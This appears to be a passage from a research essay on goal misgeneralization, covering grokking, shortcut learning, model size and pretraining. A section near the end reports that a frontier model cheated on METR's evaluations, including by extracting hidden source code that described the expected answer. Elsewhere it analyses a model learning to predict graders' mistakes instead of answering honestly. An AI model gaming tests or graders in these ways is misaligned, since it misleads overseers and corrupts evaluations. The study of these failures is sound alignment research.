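The main weakness of this account is that it relies on weight decay, while networks can also grok without it, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar preference for small weights. They also don't expect such a clean switch in realistic systems, which need many mechanisms with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. In papers from 2026, researchers mostly accept that networks go from memorizing to a compact rule, but disagree about what determines how long this takes.

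One proposal keeps the emphasis on weights. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a formula for the delay between memorizing and generalizing:

$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{post}}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the rate at which weight decay shrinks the weights, $\theta_{\text{mem}}$ is the network's weights when it has just memorized the data, and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ is its weights after it has grokked. Doubling $\gamma$ halves the delay. Raising the ratio from 7.5 to 28.5, the range in the experiments, makes the delay about two thirds longer. The formula fitted 293 training runs well. It also implies that there is no delay if the memorizing solution has the smaller weights, and there was none in 15 runs on a parity task where it did.

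*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), by the same team, gives less importance to the size of the weights. The team measured how evenly a network's internal activity spreads over its dimensions. In all 10 main runs, the activity became concentrated in fewer dimensions before the network generalized, on average 1,020 steps earlier. Disrupting this concentration while keeping the weights the same size as in normal runs delayed grokking by about 8,300 steps. The team concludes that the concentration drives the switch to generalization more directly than the size of the weights does. But a simpler type of network showed the same concentration and never grokked, so something else is needed too.

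Jeong and colleagues think the delay before generalization is the time training takes to find the right dimensions for representing the inputs. Their networks represent each of the 120 permutations as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Using only the multiplication table for the permutations, they calculated which 16 of 120 dimensions the embeddings of a successful network should occupy. Confining the embeddings to those dimensions from the start reduced the median time to generalize from 64,050 steps to 150, and the networks generalized even without weight decay. Shifting the starting embeddings toward 16 random dimensions made no difference. In ordinary runs, changing the strength of weight decay changed how long the search took. Changing the training examples also changed the delay, by tens of thousands of steps, but the embeddings still ended up in the same dimensions.

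Jeong and colleagues also found that the networks relied on a partial rule during the delay. At step 10,000, about 96 percent of the part of the output that reflected the task's structure depended on whether each permutation was even or odd. This is a real pattern in the data, but it leaves 60 possible answers, so the rule alone can be right at most 1 time in 60. The correct mechanism later became stronger than it. The partial rule was the closest thing to a proxy in these experiments, but a very poor one, because it could not have fitted the training data without memorized answers.

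Even for arithmetic, more training isn't always better. In work by Prakash and Martin, cited in the delay formula paper, accuracy on new cases collapsed again after about 10 million steps.

### A proxy is already a rule

In all these experiments, the general rule competed with memorized answers. A proxy such as "run right" is itself a general rule, so the intended goal competes with another rule.

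In Varma and colleagues' account, a mechanism loses efficiency when it gets a new example wrong and the network has to add something to fix it. Neither "run right" nor "go to the coin" gets any ordinary level wrong, so adding more of these levels makes neither less efficient, and there is no critical dataset size at which training would switch from the proxy to the intended goal. If their account is correct, longer training should strengthen whichever rule is more efficient. This is an inference, since Varma and colleagues didn't study proxies. The delay formula suggests something similar, because a late switch away from the proxy would require the proxy to have larger weights than the intended rule.

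The table shows what this predicts for training without counterexamples, depending on which rule the network learns faster and which is more efficient.

| Learned faster | More efficient | Behavior after short training | Behavior after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Proxy | pursues the proxy | pursues the proxy |
| Proxy | Intended goal | pursues the proxy | pursues the intended goal |
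| Intended goal | Proxy | pursues the intended goal | pursues the proxy |
| Intended goal | Intended goal | pursues the intended goal | pursues the intended goal |

Longer training helps only when the network learns the proxy faster but the intended goal is more efficient. It does harm when the network learns the intended goal faster but the proxy is more efficient. The shift may also be partial, since training could settle on a mixture of the two mechanisms in Varma and colleagues' simplified model.

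Langosco and colleagues expect networks to pick up proxies quickly, because an agent gets signs of progress toward them more often than toward the intended goal. If that is typical, the outcome of long training depends on efficiency, which depends on how strongly each signal reaches the network. In the earlier linear example, the wall signal was stronger and therefore more efficient. Longer training would give such an agent no reason to switch from the wall to the coin.

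Ungrokking suggests that longer training could also undo an intended goal. Suppose an agent learns to go to the coin by training on levels where the coin is placed randomly, and is then trained only on ordinary levels, where the coin is always at the right end. "Go to the coin" and "run right" now both earn full reward, and if "run right" is more efficient, further training could bring it back. But Brown and Young's maze agents largely kept their early preferences through a second stage of training, so such a reversal might be slow or might not happen.

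### When more data forces a switch

Once training includes some counterexamples, the proxy does have a cost that grows with the data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the bits needed to correct the rule's errors. With $N$ training examples, the expected total for a rule $p$ is

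$$L(p) + N\,d(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule in bits and $d(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule leaves unexplained. Suppose the intended rule leaves nothing unexplained. The proxy is the shorter solution as long as $L_{\text{proxy}} + N d_{\text{proxy}}$ is less than $L_{\text{intended}}$. Setting the two equal gives the number of examples at which the intended rule takes over:

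$$N = \frac{L_{\text{intended}} - L_{\text{proxy}}}{d_{\text{proxy}}}$$

Suppose the intended rule takes 800 bits to describe and the proxy takes 200. If the proxy needs 0.2 extra bits per example, the switch to the intended rule happens at 600 / 0.2 = 3,000 examples. At 0.02 extra bits it happens at 30,000, and with no extra bits it never happens. For a yes-or-no label, 0.2 bits means the proxy is wrong about 3 percent of the time, and 0.02 bits means it is wrong about once in 500 examples. The table gives the total description length in bits.

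| Training examples | Intended rule | Proxy, 0.2 extra bits | Proxy, 0.02 extra bits | Proxy, no counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 400 | 220 | 200 |
| 3,000 | 800 | 800 | 260 | 200 |
| 30,000 | 800 | 6,200 | 800 | 200 |
| 300,000 | 800 | 60,200 | 6,200 | 200 |

$N$ is the number of examples, not training steps. Training on the same 1,000 examples a hundred times leaves every number in the table unchanged, so in this account longer training helps only if it adds new data. Longer training does add new data in games that generate fresh levels throughout training, but not with a fixed dataset.

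Marty and colleagues tested the idea by training networks to sort images of colored handwritten digits into those below 5 and the rest. In the first test, the digit always gave the right answer, and the color, a simpler shortcut, agreed with it in 75 percent of the images. Networks relied on the color when trained on few images and on the digit when trained on many. The change was gradual, whereas an ideal compressor would switch all at once.

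The second test shows the opposite effect. The researchers flipped 15 percent of the labels at random, so a network that identified every digit correctly could match only 85 percent of the labels. They drew the images from two equally common sources and reversed the meaning of the colors between them, which made color useless by itself. Each image also had a pattern of pixels along one edge, taken from a set of 50 patterns unique to its source. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify an image's source, interpret the color accordingly, and predict every label, including the flipped ones.

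With moderate amounts of data, the networks relied on the digit, which still works when images come from a new source. With more data, they switched to a more complicated rule based on patterns and colors, which fails on new sources but fits the training labels better. Reading the digit leaves about 0.61 bits per image unexplained, and with enough images, saving those bits makes it worth learning 100 patterns.

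Marty and colleagues varied how reliable and how complicated the features were, and compared the predicted and actual dataset sizes at which each switch happened. The correlation was 0.976, but the prediction was not fully independent, because they estimated each rule's length from how many examples the same type of network needed to learn it by itself. The test supports the claim that rules learned separately in this way also compete as the formula predicts. The networks were small, and training stopped after a few passes through the data without improvement, which would cut off any slow transition like grokking.

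The second test resembles Christiano's worry about training an AI to answer questions honestly. Suppose the people who grade the answers make predictable mistakes on 1 percent of yes-or-no questions. A model that predicts the graders matches every label, while an honest model needs about 0.08 extra bits per question to account for the mistakes. If a model of the graders takes 1,000 more bits to describe than honest reporting, predicting the graders becomes the shorter solution overall after about 12,400 questions. Collecting more labels from the same graders would then favor the proxy.

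Real training may also fail to find the shorter description. In the 2020 experiments on simplicity bias, networks kept relying on an imperfect simple feature and seem to have memorized most of its exceptions, although more complicated features fitted every example. Either they had too little data for the complicated features to give a shorter description, or training could not move them away from the simple feature.

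### Networks that left a shortcut and went back

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) tested whether small transformers would abandon a shortcut during long training. Each input was a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the network had to classify their sum as odd or even. The shortcut was to answer according to whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied how often the shortcut gave the correct answer in training, and tested the networks on 2,048 lists for which it was always wrong. A run counted as a success if the network got all 2,048 right at any of the regular checks during 15,000 passes through the training data.

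The networks had one or two layers, each with one or two attention heads. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in the input. The table shows the share of 30 runs that succeeded.

| Shortcut right in training | One layer, one head | Two layers, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of examples | 33% | 10% | 0% |
| 70% of examples | 7% | 27% | 43% |
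| 90% of examples | 0% | 53% | 77% |

At 50 percent, where the shortcut is no better than chance, most networks learned neither the shortcut nor the true rule. At 90 percent, the two-layer networks learned the shortcut almost immediately and got nearly every test list wrong, but most of them later learned the true rule, after anywhere from a few hundred to over 10,000 passes. One-layer networks with a single head kept using the shortcut until the end of training. The better result at 90 percent goes against the usual advice, which Sagawa and colleagues also tested, to balance the data by discarding examples that fit the shortcut.

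Chou and Hoang's explanation is that once a network gets the shortcut-friendly examples right with high confidence, those examples hardly change its weights, so the counterexamples, which it still gets wrong, dominate training. Based only on the number of examples, the signal from the counterexamples should be 9 times as strong at 90 percent agreement. In the two-layer, two-head networks, it was about 17 times as strong on average. They say that their measurements fit this explanation but don't prove that it is the cause.

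Networks that found the true rule often lost it later. When Chou and Hoang raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.4, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs at 90 percent agreement still found the true rule at some point, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to about the level of the shortcut. Some runs with the weaker weight decay also slipped back, so the 77 percent includes networks that did not keep the rule. Varma and colleagues' account may explain this. The shortcut depends on one number and the true rule on all five, so the shortcut may produce the same output from smaller weights. Strong weight decay could then favor the shortcut even though it makes some errors. This is only a guess, because Chou and Hoang did not measure efficiency.

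Adding a second layer helped less consistently than imbalance did. In one of the four versions of the task that Chou and Hoang ran, networks had to find the remainder after dividing the sum by 3. A one-layer network did best on that version, succeeding in 50 percent of runs, and no two-layer network succeeded in more than 27 percent.

These results are the most direct evidence that long training can move a network from a proxy to the intended rule, but every experiment included training examples that contradicted the proxy. At 90 percent agreement, about 1,640 of the 16,384 training lists did so, and Chou and Hoang attribute the switch to those lists. If the proxy were right in every example, a network that learned it would have almost no training signal left to push it toward the intended rule.

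### Agents that meet their own counterexamples

An agent's own behavior can produce the counterexamples. In their 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees in a small grid world that never reset. The agent earned a reward for each tree it chopped, and trees grew back faster when more were left standing, so the intended behavior was to chop sustainably and leave the trees alone when they were scarce.

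At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually 10 trees. As it learned to chop, it cleared all the trees in most copies of the world, and for a long time it earned almost nothing. Much later it stopped chopping when only 1 to 3 trees were left, and the trees recovered. In the end it waited until there were at least 7 trees before chopping, and its world usually had between 6 and 9. Longer training therefore moved this agent from "chop trees" to "chop trees only when there are at least 7", a more complicated rule that was closer to the intended goal.

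The tree agent changed its behavior because chopping everything left no trees, and the rule then stopped earning reward. Running right in CoinRun has no such effect, since it never changes where the coin is. The tree agent also needed trees that could grow back. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct, and further training could not bring them back.

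In another of their games, the agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and it could pick up shields that destroyed any monster that hit it. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, which were nearly always too short for the monsters to disappear. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. The longer episodes helped because they included stretches without monsters, when collecting shields wasted time.

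Longer training can also help by bringing the agent's score closer to the maximum. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, an agent that always pursues the proxy can count as successfully trained if counterexamples are rare enough. If 1 percent of the levels are counterexamples and the agent earns nothing on them, it scores 1 point short of a perfect 100. Training that gets within 2 points of perfect could produce this agent, but training that gets within half a point could not. Their ordinary training method also generated new levels in every round, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorizing exceptions.

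In practice, training for substantially longer made the agents only slightly more robust in the game where the cheese usually sat on a dish. Changing which levels they trained on worked much better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used methods that estimate the agent's regret on each level, which is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. The methods store the levels with the highest regret and train on them repeatedly. An agent that heads for the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so it trains on these rare levels more and more often.

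In the switch-point formula, this raises $d_{\text{proxy}}$, the proxy's penalty per example. If the method raises the share of counterexamples from 1 in 500 to 3 in 100, and the repeated levels are varied enough to count as new data, the switch in the illustration comes after 3,000 examples instead of 30,000.

The most capable version also created new levels by making small edits to the stored ones, and it calculated the best possible score exactly. It prevented goal misgeneralization in all three games even when only 1 level in 100,000 was a counterexample. In a realistic task nobody can calculate the best score exactly, and a version that estimated it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

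With no counterexamples, these methods had nothing to find. The version with edits could still succeed if its edits could create new counterexamples, for instance by moving the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is still correct in such levels, but note that rewards may be wrong in the unusual situations where pursuing a proxy and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behavior.

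## Do larger networks rely on shortcuts more or less?

A network can keep relying on a proxy that some of its training data contradict by memorizing the exceptions, and a larger network can memorize more of them. Larger networks could therefore rely more on proxies even if size doesn't affect their preference for simple rules. Most of the evidence comes from shortcuts in classifiers. The usual measure is worst-group error, the error rate on whichever subgroup of the data the model handles worst. In a classifier that relies on a shortcut, this is normally the subgroup where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

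### Larger networks that failed on rare groups

The best-known result is that larger networks rely on shortcuts more. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained classifiers of many sizes on two image datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond hair from other hair. Few of the blond people were men, so gender was a shortcut. In Waterbirds, a set of composite images, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds had water backgrounds and most landbirds had land backgrounds, so the background was a shortcut.

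Sagawa and colleagues gave images from rare groups more weight in training, so that every group had the same total influence. If a group made up 1 percent of the images, each of its images counted 100 times. For CelebA, they trained image networks from scratch with widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they kept a pretrained network fixed, computed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its outputs, and trained only a simple classifier on those combinations.

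The smallest network trained on CelebA misclassified 25.6 percent of new images from its worst group. As the networks got wider, they came to fit every training image, but their worst-group error rose above 60 percent. On Waterbirds, the best model used 90 random features and had a worst-group error of 26.6 percent, while the models large enough to fit every training image had errors of at least 42.4 percent. Average error fell as the models grew, so a designer who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model.

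Without the extra weight on rare groups, network size made little difference because every model did badly on the worst group. Worst-group error was above 50 percent on CelebA at every width and about 44 percent on Waterbirds, although the best average errors were only 4.6 percent on CelebA and 4.2 percent on Waterbirds. Large networks therefore lost the benefit of upweighting but did no worse than small networks trained without it.

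### Why the shortcut needs fewer exceptions

The large networks made no mistakes on the blond men in the training data but misclassified most blond men they hadn't seen, so they had memorized the rare cases. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large networks tend to learn whichever solution requires memorizing the fewest examples.

One experiment used artificial data with 3,000 training points, 10 percent of which contradicted the shortcut. Each point had 100 noisy readings of the true label and 100 much cleaner readings of the shortcut. The label readings were so noisy that even their average had the wrong sign about 16 percent of the time. A network that uses the shortcut therefore has about 300 points left to memorize, while one that uses the intended feature has about 476. These counts are approximate because a network can combine the two features, but the large models did behave as the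 counts suggest, favoring the shortcut. Their worst-group error leveled off at around 55 percent, compared with 28.5 percent for the best small model. With pure noise in place of the shortcut readings, large models did better than small ones.

Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of this for a linear model with one intended feature, one shortcut and many inputs of pure noise. The noise differs from one training example to the next, so the model can put weight on one example's noise to correct its answer there without affecting the others. With $n$ training examples, $n_{\min}$ of which contradict the shortcut, the squared size of the weights satisfies

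$$\lVert w_{\text{shortcut}}\rVert^2 \le a + b\,n_{\min}, \qquad \lVert w_{\text{intended}}\rVert^2 \ge c\,n$$

for some positive constants $a$, $b$ and $c$. The shortcut solution pays for its exceptions only, while the intended solution pays for a fixed fraction of all the data. If exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut needs smaller weights, and training ends at the solution with the smallest weights. In one such case, where fewer than 1 example in 2,000 contradicts the shortcut, a large enough model gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong. A model with no noise inputs, and so no means of memorizing, gets less than a quarter wrong.

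The theorem also explains why upweighting stops working. Counting an example 100 times has a large effect on a model that gets it wrong. But once a model can fit every example, the solution with the smallest weights is the same no matter how many times each example is counted.

In this account, a larger network relies on the shortcut because it can store the exceptions, not because it has a stronger preference for simple functions. A small network that cannot store them has to find a feature that also works for the rare group. The harm should then appear around the size at which a network can fit all its training data and change little at larger sizes, as it did in the artificial data. That size depends on the amount of data, so a language model that cannot memorize its pretraining text may still be able to memorize the few thousand examples in a later stage of training.

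The networks in these experiments favored the shortcut because the intended feature was noisy and needed exceptions of its own. "Go to the coin" needs no exceptions if the rewards are correct, so the result doesn't apply directly to CoinRun. It applies better to Christiano's example, in which an honest model has to store the graders' mistakes. Sagawa and colleagues note that networks could also favor a shortcut because the true rule is accurate but more complex, and they leave that case to future work. Shah and colleagues (2020) tested a similar case, in which classifiers memorized exceptions to a simple feature.

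### When the effect reverses

Sagawa and colleagues found several conditions under which larger models did at least as well as small ones. In one, half of the artificial examples contradicted the shortcut, and large models had a lower worst-group error than every small one. By the rough count above, the shortcut would then need 1,500 exceptions, while the intended feature would still need only 476.

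When the shortcut is weak, with readings as noisy as the label readings, it needs about 680 exceptions because it also fails on many ordinary examples. In the experiments, small models did better than large ones only when the shortcut was sufficiently more informative than the intended feature.

Strong weight decay also helped, because it makes memorizing harder even for a large network. With a penalty 1,000 times the default, large CelebA networks no longer fitted all their training images. Their average error rose somewhat, but their worst-group error was much lower. A small network still had the lowest error on CelebA. On Waterbirds, larger models did better than small ones under strong weight decay, at least among the sizes tested.

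The most effective change was discarding data until every group had only as many images as the smallest, which left 3.4 percent of CelebA. A large network trained on what remained got 15.1 percent of its worst group wrong, compared with 25.6 percent for the best small network trained on all the data, and the two had about the same average error. Deleting ordinary images leaves fewer of them for a network using the intended feature to memorize, while a network using the shortcut would still have to memorize every exception.

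A recent method does something similar without knowing which images belong to which group. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, selected 10 percent of Waterbirds by estimating separately how hard each image's bird and background were to learn. Ordinary training on that selection raised worst-group accuracy by about 11 percent. They did not vary network size, but their theory gives a condition for a network to learn the shortcut before the intended feature:

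$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

Here $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature, and $\alpha$ is the share of training examples that agree with the shortcut. At 95 percent agreement, the network learns the shortcut first if it is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the intended feature. At 60 percent, the shortcut has to be more than 5 times as strong, and at 50 percent it is never learned first, however strong it is. This result is about the order of learning, while Sagawa and colleagues' account is about the final solution, but in both cases balanced data remove the shortcut's advantage.

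### Ordinary training at different sizes

Upweighting requires designers to know which examples belong to a rare group, and often they don't. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, therefore studied plain training, in which every example counts the same. They used Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks, and MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. Words such as "no" and "never" often appear in contradicting pairs, which makes them a shortcut. The researchers varied the depth and width of several kinds of network, some pretrained and some starting from random weights.

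Larger size did not increase worst-group error in any of the series. Size made almost no difference for networks trained from scratch. For pretrained networks, larger size made no difference on CelebA but steadily lowered worst-group error on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, worst-group error was about 18 percent lower for a pretrained network with 152 layers than for one with 18.

These results are more consistent with the 2020 study than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Sagawa and colleagues also found that size made little difference under plain training, because worst-group error was high at every size. With plain training, Pham and colleagues' networks likewise got only 39.47 percent of the worst Waterbirds group right, compared with 84.6 percent in earlier work for a method that uses group labels. The two papers disagree mainly about what to compare. When the groups are known,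 a small network can do well on the worst group and a larger one can lose that accuracy, but when they aren't known, accuracy is already poor and has little room to fall.

Pham and colleagues also trained their networks until they fitted nearly all the training data. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show waterbirds on land, so even the smaller networks in a series could probably memorize them. If the harm appears when a network first becomes large enough to memorize the exceptions to a shortcut, most of these comparisons started with networks already past that size.

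Only the pretrained networks improved with size. Larger pretrained networks also differ from smaller ones in what they have already learned, so the improvement may come from better concepts of birds and sentences instead of from size itself. Pham and colleagues suggest that pretraining may be a factor but leave its effect to later work.

Training settings also make it harder to compare networks of different sizes. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that networks relied less on shortcuts when trained at higher learning rates, which make each training step move the weights further. This held across artificial data, altered image sets, CelebA and Waterbirds. In one dataset, each image showed two digits and the label was the left one, but the right digit matched the label in 97.5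 percent of training images. Networks trained at high rates relied more on the left digit. Pham and colleagues used the same settings for every size within a series, so a setting that suited one size better than another could hide an effect of size or be mistaken for one. Barsbey and colleagues consider it an open question why larger networks often generalize better despite shortcuts.

### Shortcuts in the prompt

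Language models can also pick up a shortcut without any change to their weights, because they can infer a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted shortcuts in such examples. In a prompt with four labeled movie reviews, for instance, they might add the word "movie" or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the end of every review with one label. They then added the same text to new reviews with the opposite label. A model that relies on the added text instead of the review should label these new reviews incorrectly.

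Tang and colleagues report that larger models lost more accuracy. The table shows their results for the OPT models, which come in several sizes, averaged over four datasets.

| Parameters | Accuracy on ordinary texts | Loss from a planted word | Loss from a planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
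| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

The trend depends almost entirely on the largest model, since the other three show no consistent order. But on product reviews with a planted sentence, the largest model lost the least accuracy of the four. It was also slightly more accurate than the smallest model when a sentence was planted, at about 57 percent compared with 54, because it started from a higher level. Tang and colleagues found a much larger gap between two older GPT-2 models, but the smaller one was right only 50 to 52 percent of the time on two-way questions, which is close to guessing, so it had almost no accuracy to lose.

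The same pattern appeared in a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, two of which used correct but misleading examples. In one of these, Hindsight Neglect, the prompt described ten bets and said whether each had been the right decision. In these examples, every good bet had won and every bad one had lost. The model then had to judge a bet with a 94 percent chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6 percent chance of winning 5, for an average loss of 46.70 dollars, which the player happened to win. Small models answered at random. Larger ones did worse than random because they judged the bet by how it turned out.

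McKenzie and colleagues explain results like this by distinguishing the intended task from an easier task that resembles it. The smallest models can do neither. Larger ones can do only the easy task, so they confidently give the wrong answer. Still larger ones may be able to do the intended task, and their performance recovers. GPT-4 did well on Hindsight Neglect, and models in Google's PaLM series got worse and then much better as they grew. Models from DeepMind and Anthropic were still getting worse at the largest sizes in the contest. McKenzie and colleagues regard such failures as a form of goal misgeneralization.

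The explanation covers what a model can do, but not which task it will choose when it can do both and the examples fit both. The recovery of GPT-4 and PaLM suggests that very capable models tend to choose the intended task, at least when the question states it plainly. In Hindsight Neglect, the question is whether the player made the right decision, and people readily understand that this is different from whether the player won. CoinRun agents were given no such statement of the goal.

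### More recent language models

Later work suggests that larger models can be better at knowing when to ignore a shortcut. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They also asked each model for the length of each river, to check whether its choice matched its own figures. Models often contradicted their figures and would have been right more often if they had followed them.

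Three surface cues explained many of the contradictions: which item came first in the question, which was more famous, and which had a name associated with words like "longest". For the smallest models, a simple formula based on these cues predicted the choice better than the model's own numerical estimates did. Item order had the strongest effect. One model with 1.7 billion parameters was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favored.

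The models with 32 billion parameters relied on their own numbers more when those numbers were more accurate, while models with 7 or 8 billion did not. Two of the smaller models had more accurate numbers than some much bigger ones but still chose worse. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models do better because they choose better between knowledge and cues. The cues still affected models of every size. Asking the models to reason step by step moved all of them toward using their numbers and narrowed the gap between sizes.

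Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, come closest to a test of size alone in language models. They used the sentence pairs of MultiNLI and a harder set called ANLI, whose writers tried to fool existing models and so left fewer cues. They removed all the nouns, which often leaves pairs that people cannot label, and measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

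$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{changed}} - c}{s_{\text{original}} - c}$$

Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, which is one third with three possible labels. A model whose accuracy falls from 89 to 72 percent keeps about 70 percent of its advantage over guessing.

The 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 were trained on the same data. Without nouns, the smaller model kept 68 percent of its advantage on MultiNLI and the larger kept 70 percent. On ANLI, they kept 14 and 19 percent, respectively. The larger model was 10 points more accurate on the original ANLI, but it was no less able to answer from the remaining cues.

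The cues seem to come from how people wrote the questions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected 368 new pairs, which no model could have seen in training. All eight language models they tested kept more of their advantage on pairs written in MultiNLI's style than on pairs written without its best-known cues.

If a model stays accurate when the nouns are removed, the remaining words are enough for it to do well, but it may not rely on them when it has the whole sentence. The river comparison tests something different, because the cues and the model's own knowledge can point to different answers. Larger models may therefore be just as able to use a shortcut but less likely to follow it when they have something better. In both studies, models that reasoned before answering departed from the usual pattern. Grok 4.7, the only such model in the experiment that removed nouns, kept about as much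 of its advantage on ANLI as on MultiNLI, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution because they tested it on only 400 pairs per task.

### What changed along with size

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what else differed between the small and large models.

| Experiment | What changed with size | Reliance on shortcuts in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA and Waterbirds, rare groups upweighted | width, or number of random combinations | higher once they fit all the training data |
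| Image and language classifiers from random weights, plain training | width or depth | about the same |
| Pretrained classifiers, plain training | size and what the network had already learned | lower on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, the same on CelebA |
| Planted text in prompts, OPT models | size within one family | higher in the largest model |
| Misleading examples in prompts, contest tasks | parameters, training data and computing time | higher, then lower in some families |
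| Comparisons of rivers and other items | size, across several families | lower |
| Sentences without nouns, OLMo 3 | size, with the same training data | about the same |

In the experiments that varied size most cleanly, larger size either increased reliance on shortcuts or had no effect. Reliance fell with size in pretrained models, where a larger network also has more knowledge. Only experiments that train networks show which rule a network learns in training, because a model that reads examples in a prompt has already been trained. Larger size can reduce reliance in training experiments too. Most of Chou and Hoang's two-layer networks abandoned a shortcut that one-layer networks kept.

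The training data in all of these experiments included some examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, so size could affect how a network dealt with them. If the shortcut were always right in training, the network would have no exceptions to memorize, and Sagawa and colleagues' mechanism would give no reason for size to matter.

### Cheating on METR's tests

Evidence about the most capable models is less direct. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

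The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

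Cheating resembles pursuing a proxy, since the model passes the test without doing the work. But cheating may earn more reward in training than honest work, whereas pursuing a proxy earns about as much as pursuing the intended goal. Suppose a model in training can solve 80 percent of its tasks honestly and can get credit for another 5 percent only by exploiting a fault in the scoring. Training would favor exploiting the fault, which raises the share of rewarded tasks to 85 percent, even if doing so were much more complicated than honest work. The behavior alone therefore gives no information about simplicity bias. METR does not say in its post how OpenAI's training rewarded such behavior.

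A more capable model may also cheat more because it can find faults that a weaker model would miss. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It did not compare different-sized versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, so its result cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of training and instructions.

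## Does pretraining make the intended goal cheap to learn?

Before a language model gets any goal, it learns to predict text in a long stage called pretraining. Its designers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset chosen for the task. By then the model probably has concepts of coins, honesty and human approval, especially if Wentworth is right that many such concepts are natural abstractions. Fine-tuning only has to connect the model's behavior to a concept it already has, so optimists expect the intended goal to be easy to learn.

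### What a reference to a concept costs

Carlsmith compared a goal to the address of an entry in a database of concepts. If a model has 1,000,000 concepts, and each is equally easy to use as a goal, an address takes about 20 bits, since $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$. The model may need far more parameters to represent honesty than to represent flattery, but it has already learned both, so specifying either as a goal takes about 20 bits.

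If both goals in the earlier CoinRun example are references, each takes 20 bits, and "run right" loses its 900-bit advantage over "go to the coin". With no counterexamples, the odds formula then gives even odds however strong the simplicity bias is, so a larger network would be no more likely than a smaller one to learn the intended goal. A single counterexample would make "run right" the longer rule, because storing it as an exception takes 21 bits.

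Real concepts are unlikely to be equally available. If a model would use a given concept as a goal with probability $p$, referring to that concept takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A concept a thousand times as likely to be used as another therefore takes about 10 fewer bits. Some goals also combine several concepts. For example, being truthful, in terms the user understands, unless the answer would cause harm, requires at least four. At 20 bits each, they take at least 80 bits, plus the bits that specify how they fit together. A proxy that needs only one 20-bit concept would be at least 60 bits shorter.

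Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining could help in a similar way, because a pretrained model has already absorbed some of the structure that the robust rule needs. The rule would then take fewer additional bits, and the model would switch to it from a shortcut sooner. In the earlier illustration with a 200-bit proxy, cutting the intended rule from 800 bits to 300 would bring the switch forward from 3,000 examples to 500. They didn't test this, since all their networks started from random weights. Pretraining could also shorten the description of the proxy, and then the switch might come no sooner.

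### Predicting text and satisfying people

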